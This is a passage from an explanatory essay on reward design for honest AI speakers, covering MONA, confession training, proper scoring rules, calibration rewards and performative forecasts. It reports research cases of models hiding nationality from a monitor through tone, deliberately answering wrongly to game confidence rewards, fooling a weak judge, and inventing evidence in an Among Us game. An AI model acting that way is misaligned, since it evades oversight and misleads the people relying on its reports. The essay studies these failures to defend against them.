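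An agent can still cause harm that it has no motive to cause, as the recommendation experiment showed. The method makes an agent safe only if the protected variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely damage it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt mention that the articles a user finds most interesting might also be the ones that radicalise them. Likewise, a professor rewarded for short letters could leave out students' weaknesses to save space, and mislead employers as badly as one who flatters students. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think it plausible that political beliefs are stable, because they already withstand pressure from many sides, but say that stability is hard to prove for any variable.

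Removing the speaker's incentive to influence the listener has a drawback even when it works. Sahbane and colleagues point out that the speaker then won't persuade, teach or coordinate with the listener either. This may be acceptable for a recommender, which can still deliver articles without changing anyone's tastes, but it leaves little to do for an agent whose whole job is to tell people things.

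### Myopic training and approval

More recent work has kept the idea of removing an incentive while looking for something to put in its place. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were concerned with agents that collect undeserved reward through plans spread over several steps. Under MONA, an agent gets no credit for what its action leads to later. It learns only from the reward for the present step plus an overseer's approval, which estimates how useful the step will be:

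score of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

They prove that an agent trained this way has no control incentive over later states or rewards, although it still has one over the approval. In the barging example, pushing the person into the river earns no immediate reward, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1 unless the overseer approves of the push.

One experiment with MONA is in effect a study of covert messages. A language model from Google's Gemini family read a loan application, rewrote it without the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher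 than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities than for others, and to use those differences when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. With MONA, the rewriting step received no reward from the later decision, and no such code developed.

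The code came back when approval depended on results. In this variant, a frozen copy of a decision-maker read each rewritten application, and the rewriter's approval score was the reward earned by the copy's decision. The rewriter soon learned to signal nationality through tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. Because the frozen copy is a listener, rewarding the rewriter for the copy's success recreated the incentive that MONA had removed. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar gap in their diagrams: an agent trained only to please a critic can act as if it were optimizing for the critic's reward, because the critic has learned to predict that reward.

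MONA seems to be a less selective kind of path-specific objective, since it ignores every effect that runs through the future, while the 2022 method ignores effects through one chosen variable. This is an interpretation, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't call MONA path-specific, though they compare it with two earlier proposals that the 2022 paper had classified that way.

For a professor writing a single letter, MONA helps less than the loan experiment might suggest. If the reward for the hire belongs to the same step as the letter, MONA changes nothing. If the designer treats the hire as a later outcome and drops it, the professor's reward depends on whether an overseer approves of the letter, which gives the professor a reason to flatter the overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA doesn't solve sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear, because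 sycophancy takes only one step. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor. They also expect some loss of performance wherever the overseer can't see why a good action is good.

They add that a model might still pursue such plans because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere in training. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. In its experiments, which varied the role and goals in a language model's prompt, a profit-maximising role still increased concealment when concealment worked against the model's stated goal. A diagram built from the stated goal would not have included the cause of that behaviour.

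### Confessions with a reward of their own

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first gives a main answer, which is rewarded as usual for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. A system message then prompts the model for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed and reports whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the main answer's reward. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), four of the researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line, because the model gets a reward for turning itself in and keeps what it earned by misbehaving.

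One can describe OpenAI's method in terms of path-specific objectives, though its announcement doesn't mention them. The method removes the path from the confession to the main reward, so lying in the confession can't protect that reward. It also directly rewards the confession for accuracy, which the betting game didn't do.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. OpenAI attributes most of the misses to the model not realising it had gone wrong, in which case its confessions would be honest but inaccurate.

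In a harder test, OpenAI trained both the main answers and the confessions against a weak judge that the model could fool. The main answers got worse while appearing to improve, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI explains this by assuming that an account backed by evidence is easier to produce truthfully than to invent, and says this assumption needs more testing. The experiments were small, and the assumption might not hold for a model much better at inventing evidence.

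The two outputs also share one set of weights, so training on confessions could in theory alter the main answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) prevents this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Developers switch the adapter off while the main model answers, so training it can't change the main model's behaviour.

A confession reports misbehaviour but doesn't prevent it. A professor trained this way would keep praising weak students and then file a private note admitting it, which would help whoever supervises the professor but not the employer. Showing the employer the note before the hire would give the professor the same reason to falsify it as to inflate the letter, because the professor's pay would depend on the hire and the hire would depend on the note.

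## Paying for accurate probabilities with scoring rules

A speaker that gains nothing from the listener's decision has no incentive to be informative, so a designer who wants useful letters has to reward accuracy directly. If the professor knows every student's quality and the truth comes out later, the designer can pay for true statements and charge for false ones. But a professor who relies on an exam may think a student has a 70% chance of being strong, and these payments give the professor no reason to mention the 30% chance that the student isn't. A scoring rule instead bases the payment on the probability the professor reports and whether the student turns out to be strong.

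### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a payment. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters maximise the payment they expect by stating what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if any other statement lowers the payment they expect. During the 1970s, researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology developed the idea into a standard way of assessing forecasts, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

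Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a professor who states probability q that a student is strong gets q if the student turns out strong and 1 − q otherwise. If the professor believes the probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.7 on average, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The Brier score repairs this by squaring. It charges the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a strong student and 0 for a weak one. If the professor believes p and states q, the expected penalty is

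p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. (Gneiting and Raftery's version adds up the errors for both outcomes, so it is twice as large.) The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and the second is the penalty for uncertainty, which even an honest professor incurs.

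The second term makes the Brier score also reward knowing more, which calibration alone does not. A professor who states 1/3 for every student receives an average penalty of 2/9 per student, while one who knows and reports each student's quality receives no penalty.

The log score is another strictly proper rule. It pays the natural logarithm of the probability reported for the actual outcome, which is ln q for a strong student and ln(1 − q) for a weak one. The expected payment changes with q at the rate p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes.

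| Stated chance that a student is strong, when the student is weak | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

There are many other proper rules, and Gneiting and Raftery show that they all have the same geometry. An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against its belief, is a curve that bends upwards. If the forecaster reports a different probability, its expected score is the height, at its actual belief, of the tangent drawn at the reported probability. An upward-bending curve never falls below its tangents, so no misreport can have a higher expected score than an honest report.

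### Rewarding an answer together with its confidence

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward a wild guess costs nothing, and the model has no reason to admit that it was guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model finish each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1, and subtracted its Brier penalty:

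reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer gets a reward of 0.96 and a wrong one gets −0.64. The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

With this reward, the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has chance p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and 0 for nonsense given with zero confidence. The penalty alone would favor nonsense, because it is smallest when the model is certain, and a model can always be certain that a nonsense answer is wrong.

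The log score doesn't combine with correctness in this way. At p = 0.6, an honest model expects

0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07

so it would do better to give a surely wrong answer at zero confidence and collect 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus for correctness fixes the problem for any score with bounded penalties. No finite bonus fixes it for the log score, because the penalty for being right at near-zero confidence grows without limit.

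They checked this on a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and was asked to predict the next one. It could decline by giving an invalid answer at zero confidence. With the log score, it declined almost every time and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time and its confidence was well calibrated.

### What RLCR achieved

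The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Damani and colleagues trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of these questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested each version on the kind of task it was trained on and on several others.

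To compute the calibration error in the table, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA comparison) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
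| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics comparison) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the tasks used for training, RLCR barely reduced accuracy and removed most of the calibration error. Most of the calibration improvement came from the reward. Prompting the model trained on HotpotQA with a correctness-only reward to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that step. The improvement was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

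The results on unfamiliar tasks are less reassuring. RLCR roughly halved the error there, but its confidence was still off by more than 20 points on average, which makes it hard to act on. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the confidences for incompatible answers often added up to more than 1. Luck also affected the averages. The correctness-only model claimed 85–100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90% right.

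### Gaming the confidence reward

Damani and colleagues also trained with the log score on HotpotQA. Accuracy fell slightly, to 59.5%, but the model didn't start giving wrong answers on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find this problem on ordinary datasets in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, so it isn't limited to toy tasks.

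The reward can be any pair of functions, f(c) for a correct answer at confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. In a good scheme, higher confidence must raise the reward for a correct answer and lower it for a wrong one. Stating the true chance of being right must give the highest expected reward. When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward must also rise with its chance of being right, or it will learn to give worse answers.

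Under a proper rule, a small improvement in the chance of being right raises the expected reward by f(c) − g(c) times the improvement. To meet this last requirement, a scheme must therefore never reward a correct answer less than a wrong one at the same confidence. This condition is most likely to fail near zero confidence, where f is lowest and g is highest. RLCR just meets it, because both rewards are 0 there. Doubling the Brier penalty violates it, because a correct answer at zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one earns 0. As a result, a model does better to answer wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below 0.5. With correctness plus the log score, the cutoff is about 0.65.

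Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) with these schemes and others. The table gives accuracy on some of their question sets.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53% | 63% | 21% | 32% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 51% | 63% | 20% | 31% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 0% | 53% | 10% | 32% |
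| Correctness and log score | 0% | 20% | 2% | 27% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the schemes that fail the check reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones, which suggests that the model gave up selectively. Some of its replies were "Unknown" at zero confidence, which is honest but withholds an answer that might have been right.

The theory predicts a model's incentives better than its behaviour. The BigMath model answered only a third of the hard questions correctly, so it should have given up on many of them too, but with the doubled Brier score it hardly did. Tan and colleagues don't settle when gaming appears in practice, and Damani and colleagues suspect that it depends on the data and the size of the model. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores passes the check, yet it reached only 33% on the easy DeepMath questions.

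A designer who prefers the log score can scale it down. When Tan and colleagues divided it by about 5.3, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. A small incentive to give up remains when confidence is below 1 in 203, and they suggest removing it by not allowing confidences that low. They also designed safe schemes that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The trained models were mostly biased in the direction the theory predicts, which could help a designer who fears exaggeration more than excessive caution.

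### Several answers at once

A single answer with one confidence summarizes some beliefs poorly. For example, a doctor may think that tuberculosis is the most likely explanation for a cough but still want to mention pneumonia. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extended RLCR to a list of distinct answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list minus the average Brier penalty over all the answers.

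On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, a Qwen3-8B model trained to give three answers per question found more of the correct diagnoses than a single-answer RLCR model sampled three times. It also used less than half as much text. Its first answer was right less often, 43% against 55%, but its confidence in that answer was just as well calibrated. On programming problems, the three-answer model was both more accurate and better calibrated.

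On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the calibration error of the model's first answer was 0.31, against 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 1, although the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. The reward penalises this, but Puri and colleagues found that training didn't remove it. Such confidences mislead a listener because they leave no probability that all three answers are wrong.

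### A speaker with a stake in the decision

None of these models was rewarded for being believed, whereas the professor gets a reward of 1 for every hire. Suppose the professor states a probability for each student, and the employer hires every student given 0.5 or above. The designer subtracts a weighted Brier penalty from the professor's reward.

If the professor believes a student is strong with probability 0.4, stating 0.5 instead increases the expected penalty by the weight times (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01, but gets the student hired, which is worth 1 to the professor. Honesty is therefore optimal only if the weight is at least 100. For a belief p below 0.5, the required weight is 1/(0.5 − p)².

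| Professor's belief | Weight needed for honesty | Employer's expected loss from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 400 | 0.1 |
| 0.49 | 10,000 | 0.02 |

No finite weight on the score prevents exaggeration for every belief below 0.5, because the penalty for stating 0.5 shrinks to zero as the belief approaches 0.5, while the gain from a hire stays at 1. The log score has the same problem. Its penalty for stating 0.5 with a belief of 0.4 is about 0.02, so preventing that exaggeration takes a weight of about 50, and beliefs closer to 0.5 require ever larger weights, without limit.

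This failure is less serious than it looks, because the remaining exaggerations are the ones that harm the employer least. At a weight of 100, the students whom the professor gets hired by exaggerating have a chance of being strong between 0.4 and 0.5, and the employer loses at most 0.2 on each. In the original game, where the professor is certain about every student, a weight above 4 removes any gain from lying.

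An employer that learns would notice that students rated at exactly 0.5 do worse on average than their rating implies, and would stop hiring them. If the professor's beliefs around 0.5 are evenly spread, the two can settle into a pattern where the employer hires only students rated 0.55 or above. The professor then states 0.55 for every student it believes has a 45% to 55% chance of being strong, and these students are on average just worth hiring. A student with a 52% chance needs an exaggerated letter to get the job.

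Raising the weight makes rewards noisier. At a weight of 100, the penalty for an honest report of 0.4 is 36 if the student turns out strong and 16 if weak. That chance difference of 20 is far larger than the value of the decision, which is 1, so a learning agent needs many letters to find the pattern. A heavy weight can also bring back the gaming that Tan and colleagues found. The professor has to rate whichever students it gets, but a speaker that chooses its own claims could avoid the penalty by making only claims that are certainly false and reporting them as false. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the reward for correct claims along with the weight.

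### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

The professor's letter doesn't change how strong a student is, but many forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict. If the professor predicts that a student will have a job by summer, the letter affects whether that happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy, who gave an early general account of proper scoring rules in 1956, explicitly assumed that forecasters can't influence the event.

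If a forecast can affect the outcome, the score itself gives the forecaster a stake in that outcome, even if it receives no other reward. The expected Brier penalty includes the term p(1 − p), where p is the outcome's true probability. This term shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. Normally the forecaster can't change it, but if its forecast moves p, it can lower its expected penalty by making the outcome easier to predict.

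*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. A forecast is honest here if it matches the probability of a run after the forecast is published. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. The table applies the Brier score to that formula.

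| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast gives a bank run a probability of 100%. This forecast is inaccurate, because announcing it raises the real chance of a run only to 95%. Even among the honest forecasts, one that leads to the bank probably surviving scores the same as one that leads to it probably failing.

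Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there is some situation of this kind where the best-scoring forecast is not honest, even when there is only one honest forecast and readers react mildly. Under fairly general assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it assigns some outcome zero probability. They also bound the error, which is small when forecasts have little influence. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, where the largest possible distance is 1.41. These were toy worlds with simple reactions, so the figure is weak evidence about any real audience.

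For questions with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the world reacts to the forecast. But the rule must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on it might forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. For three or more outcomes, there is a proof that no proper rule can push the error below a level set by the forecast's influence.

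### Partial remedies

If the designer knows what a hire is worth to the professor, the simplest remedy is to charge the professor that amount for each hire. This cancels the professor's stake, so any positive weight on the Brier score is enough for honest reports. Even a rough estimate helps. A charge that is off by 0.1 still reduces the weight needed at a belief of 0.4 from 100 to 10. But a speaker owned by someone else may have gains that the designer can't see.

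The designer can also choose a score that matches the listener's interests. Oesterheld and colleagues describe earlier results showing that, when forecasts drive a decision, the score must align with the decision maker's payoff. The designer could, for instance, pay the professor a multiple of the employer's profit or loss on each hire. Hiring a student with a 40% chance of being strong loses the employer 0.2 on average, so a multiple of 5 cancels the professor's gain of 1. For a student with a 49% chance, the multiple is 50, compared with a weight of 10,000 for the Brier score. But this payment gives the professor no reason to distinguish a 60% student from a 90% one, because the employer hires both.

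It does have the practical advantage of needing results only for hired students. If a Brier penalty were applied only to hires, the professor could have a reason to keep excellent candidates out. At a weight of 100, the professor expects to lose 9 and gain 1 by honestly rating a student at 0.9, so it would prefer that the student not be hired. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a proposal for decision makers to randomise. If the employer sometimes hires students with low ratings and sometimes rejects those with high ones, it can weight the results it sees to account for those it doesn't.

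The employer can also weaken the professor's stake by hiring each student with a probability equal to the number in the letter. A small exaggeration then raises the chance of a hire only slightly. The professor maximises q − weight × (q − p)², where q is the probability it reports and p is the one it believes, so it overstates by 1/(2 × weight). At a weight of 100 that is half a percentage point at nearly every belief, and the employer can subtract it. But the employer then hires some students it would rather reject, losing 0.08 on average for each student with a 40% chance. It also has to stick to the lottery, even though it would do better on any given letter by ignoring it.

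Some remedies address only forecasts that change their own outcomes. In one, training holds the outcome probabilities fixed while it adjusts the forecast, then publishes the new forecast, collects fresh outcomes and repeats. Because the forecaster gets no credit for changing the outcome, it settles on an honest forecast under suitable conditions. In the bank example, retraining from an initial forecast of 50% leads to 10%, and from 70% it leads to 90%. The starting point therefore decides whether the bank is likely to fail, which is still a concern, though better than having an optimiser decide it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets, where many traders bet on the outcome, also come close to honest forecasts if each trader has little influence.

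Designers can also score forecasts that nobody acts on. Most earlier work on question-answering AI systems tried something like this, asking for predictions about a world in which the prediction has no effect. For letters, the employer could seal a random share, decide on those students without reading them, and score only the sealed letters. A professor who earns only the score then has no reason to steer the outcome, but one who also earns 1 per hire still does, because the unsealed letters get students hired. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, combines forecasts that affect their outcomes with audits, and gives a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in that model. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes scoring conditional forecasts. For example, a letter could state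 how likely the student is to do well if hired. That question leaves out whether the student is hired, which the professor can influence, but the professor still has an interest in the answer.

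## Rewarding the speaker when listeners come to believe the truth

Scoring rules need a stated probability, and most messages don't contain one. An invented symbol has no number in it, and people writing recommendation letters often convey doubt through faint praise. A designer can instead reward the speaker according to how accurate the listener's beliefs are after receiving the message. The reward then depends on anything in the message that affects those beliefs, including its tone. A professor who truthfully writes that a student "came top of the class" when the class had only one student would get a lower reward, because the employer ends up wrong about the student.

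Such a payment can reward any change in the listener's mind, or only a change towards the truth.

### Influence and accuracy

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for influence. They took the listener's chance of choosing each action after a message, and compared it with the listener's average chance over all the messages the speaker might have sent. The reward is the size of the gap:

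influence = sum over actions of new chance × ln(new chance / average chance)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

A simplified version measures influence on the employer's beliefs instead of its actions. Suppose the employer initially thinks a student has a 1/3 chance of being strong and trusts the letters completely. If the professor praises a weak student, the employer becomes certain that the student is strong, and the influence is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. An honest letter raises the employer's belief that the student is weak from 2/3 to certainty, an influence of only ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats. The professor gets a larger reward for lying because the lie surprises the employer more.

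An accuracy reward equals the change in the probability that the employer assigns to the truth. For the weak student, honesty raises that probability from 2/3 to 1, giving a reward of 1/3, while lying lowers it from 2/3 to 0, giving a reward of -2/3.

| Student | Letter | Influence reward | Accuracy reward | Reward for the hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Praise | 1.10 | +2/3 | 1 |
| Strong | No praise | 0.41 | −1/3 | 0 |
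| Weak | Praise | 1.10 | −2/3 | 1 |
| Weak | No praise | 0.41 | +1/3 | 0 |

The influence column is the same for both kinds of student because the formula doesn't include the student's quality. Adding this reward to the professor's reward for hires would make lying more attractive.

Measures of deception also need to distinguish changing a listener's beliefs from making them less accurate. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested language models in conversations such as one between a seller who knows a house's features and a buyer who doesn't. An earlier metric, deceptive regret, measures how far the buyer's beliefs move in any direction, so a seller who corrects a buyer's mistake is scored as deceptive. The researchers proposed belief misalignment, the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the real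 features, and found that it matched human judgments of deception better than the other metrics they tested. They reported that a model trained to reduce deception over whole conversations was 77.6% less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models.

### When influence leads to useful messages

Influence rewards produced useful communication in the games that Jaques and colleagues studied. Agents moved around a grid collecting apples, and did better as a group if they showed restraint or shared the work of cleaning a river. Each agent had one network output for actions, trained only on the reward for apples, and another for messages, which could also be trained on the influence reward. In the river game, the best setting gave the message output no reward for apples.

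Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker can influence such a listener only by being useful. The listener can ignore messages, and its actions are trained only on the apples it collects, so it will respond to a message only if responding helps it collect them. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more open to influence also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in the river game and 0.34 in the other game. This is suggestive at most, because some settings may have made agents better at everything. Listeners also responded selectively, with a speaker's influence rising above its average in fewer than one in ten time steps.

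Lin and colleagues see this selective listening as a weakness. In their view, the method lacks an obedience constraint, a requirement that the listener do at least as well by acting on a message as by ignoring it. Jaques and colleagues rely on the listener to enforce that requirement by no longer listening. They acknowledge that this may fail in a single encounter, because it depends on a liar losing influence over repeated encounters.

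It may fail in repeated encounters too. As in the unmodified letter game, a speaker's update can leave out the later harm that a lie does through the listener's learning. Even a speaker that keeps its listener's trust needn't be fully honest. If the employer hires exactly the students who get praise, the original formula makes the influence of a letter ln(1/share of students who get that letter). With honest letters, a third of the students get praise, so a letter with praise has an influence of 1.10 and one without has 0.41, as in the table. A professor rewarded only for influence would therefore praise more students until both letters were equally common, for example by praising all the strong students and a quarter of the weak ones. The employer would still profit enough to keep listening.

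### How large the accuracy reward must be

Suppose the designer adds the accuracy reward, multiplied by a weight w, to the professor's reward of 1 per hire. For a weak student,

praise earns 1 − (2/3)w

no praise earns (1/3)w

The two are equal at w = 1, so the weight must be at least 1 to offset the gain from a hire and above 1 to make honesty strictly better.

A less trusting employer requires a larger weight. If the employer has learned that half of the weak students get praise, a praised student has an even chance of being strong, which is just enough for a hire. Praising a weak student now raises the employer's belief only to 1/2, so it reduces accuracy by half as much as before. The student still gets hired, so the weight has to be 2.

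The professor's own doubt has a similar effect. If the professor thinks a student has a 40% chance of being strong, praising the student to a trusting employer lowers expected accuracy by only 0.2, so the weight has to be 5. At 49% it has to be 50. Rewarding the professor with a multiple of the employer's profit required the same numbers, because with these payoffs both schemes penalize a bad hire equally.

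The accuracy reward encourages honesty even when the letters are almost meaningless, as they are early in training. Suppose the professor praises 60% of strong students and 50% of weak ones. An employer that knows this estimates a 37.5% chance that a praised student is strong, and about 29% for an unpraised one. It hires neither, so a reward that depends on hires gives the professor no reason to become more honest. The accuracy reward does, because an honest letter already moves the employer's belief slightly toward the truth. While nobody is getting hired, the professor also has nothing to gain from lying, so any positive weight on the accuracy reward is enough to favor honesty.

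This reward works only if the listener's beliefs respond to weak evidence. A listener that hasn't learned what the messages mean gives the speaker nothing to learn from, so the designer may have to train both the speaker and the listener.

### Teaching players to find an imposter

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to play both sides of a text version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates and one imposter move between rooms. The crewmates try to finish tasks, and can't see what happens around them while doing so. The imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, the surviving players discuss it, each speaking twice, and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting the imposter or finishing all the tasks.

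It is hard to tell from a reward for winning whether a particular message helped. The game therefore surveys the crewmates before the discussion and after every message, recording each crewmate's probability of voting for each player. The surveys don't affect the game, but they supply two training signals.

The first signal trains listening. At each survey, a crewmate's loss is

listening loss = −ln(probability it gives to the real imposter)

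This is the negative log score of the crewmate's own belief. It trains crewmates to interpret both what they have seen and what others tell them.

The other signal trains speaking. It adds up the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the real imposter, and pays the speaker for the change:

speaking reward = total after the message − total before it

If three surviving crewmates each assign the imposter a probability of 1/3, the total is 1. A message that raises two of those probabilities to 2/3 brings the total to 5/3, and the speaker earns the increase of 2/3. This is the accuracy reward from the letter game, extended to several listeners. Imposters trained on the same reward with the sign reversed, so they earned more by leading crewmates away from the truth.

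When all the crewmates learned together, they found ways to win without a real discussion. In some runs they learned to stay silent, so that only the imposter spoke, and then voted out whoever had spoken. This won almost every game at first, but it would fail if the imposter had also learned to stay silent or if one of the crewmates had not. To prevent this, the researchers froze one crewmate that had trained only on listening, so the others had to keep sending messages it could understand. A separate penalty for straying from the original language model kept the messages in English.

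The untrained models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, won less than 20% of games. Reinforcement learning on game rewards alone raised the win rate considerably, and the full method roughly doubled that higher rate. When Sarkar and colleagues trained imposters and crewmates against each other over several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the random seed.

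Most of the improvement over plain reinforcement learning came from the listening loss. Without it, even a model that could initially identify imposters soon lost that ability and voted at random. Adding the speaking reward brought a relatively small gain, because the language model already tended to share its suspicions. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training listeners than for rewarding speakers.

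### True beliefs from false messages

The trained crewmates often invented evidence to get the right player ejected. In one published discussion, a player has found Purple's body in room (2,0). Green first says that it doesn't know who did it, then says that Red killed Blue in a different room. Blue, who is alive, speaks next and agrees that Red is the imposter. Red is indeed the imposter, and the group votes Red out.

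The speaking reward permits a speaker to invent evidence for a true accusation, because it depends only on the crewmates' belief about who the imposter is. What a message says about rooms, bodies and witnesses affects the reward only by making the accusation more or less convincing. For example, if Red is the imposter, "I saw Red leaving" might raise a listener's belief that Red is the imposter from 0.3 to 0.5, while "I saw Red do it" might raise it from 0.3 to 0.9. The second message would then earn three times as much reward, whether or not the speaker saw anything.

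The listening loss doesn't correct the problem either, because it trains listeners to name the right imposter, not to judge whether a particular claim is true. As long as accusers are usually right, a listener can do well by believing the accusation and ignoring the details. The players may then come to use "Red killed Blue" to mean "I suspect Red", which works between them but would mislead an outsider who took it literally. Believing accusations this way probably also helps imposters, who learned to imitate the crewmates' accusations. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter.

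A reward that rises linearly with the listener's belief also encourages crewmates to exaggerate when they aren't sure who the imposter is, which is usually the case. The paper doesn't discuss this problem. Suppose a listener gives each of three suspects a probability of 1/3, while the speaker gives Red 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. If the speaker passes on this belief, the expected probability the listener gives the real imposter is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, up from 1/3, for a reward of about 0.11. If the speaker instead makes the listener certain that it's Red, the expected probability is 0.6 and the reward is about 0.27. Using a proper scoring rule instead of a linear reward would remove this incentive, but it wouldn't stop a speaker who is sure of the answer from inventing evidence for it.

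Sarkar and colleagues aren't certain why the crewmates make things up. Small models may keep track of their observations poorly, in which case some of the false statements would be mistakes, and larger models might make fewer. The researchers still consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game, and name truthfulness as a goal for future work.

Combining two of the metrics that Abdulhai and colleagues compare might partly solve this problem. For the falsehood count, a judge who knows the facts decides whether each statement is false. This metric would catch Green's story but miss the class of one, while belief misalignment would do the opposite. A designer who wants both true statements and correct beliefs could include both metrics in the reward, but would then have to check individual claims.

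### Scoring a reader's forecast

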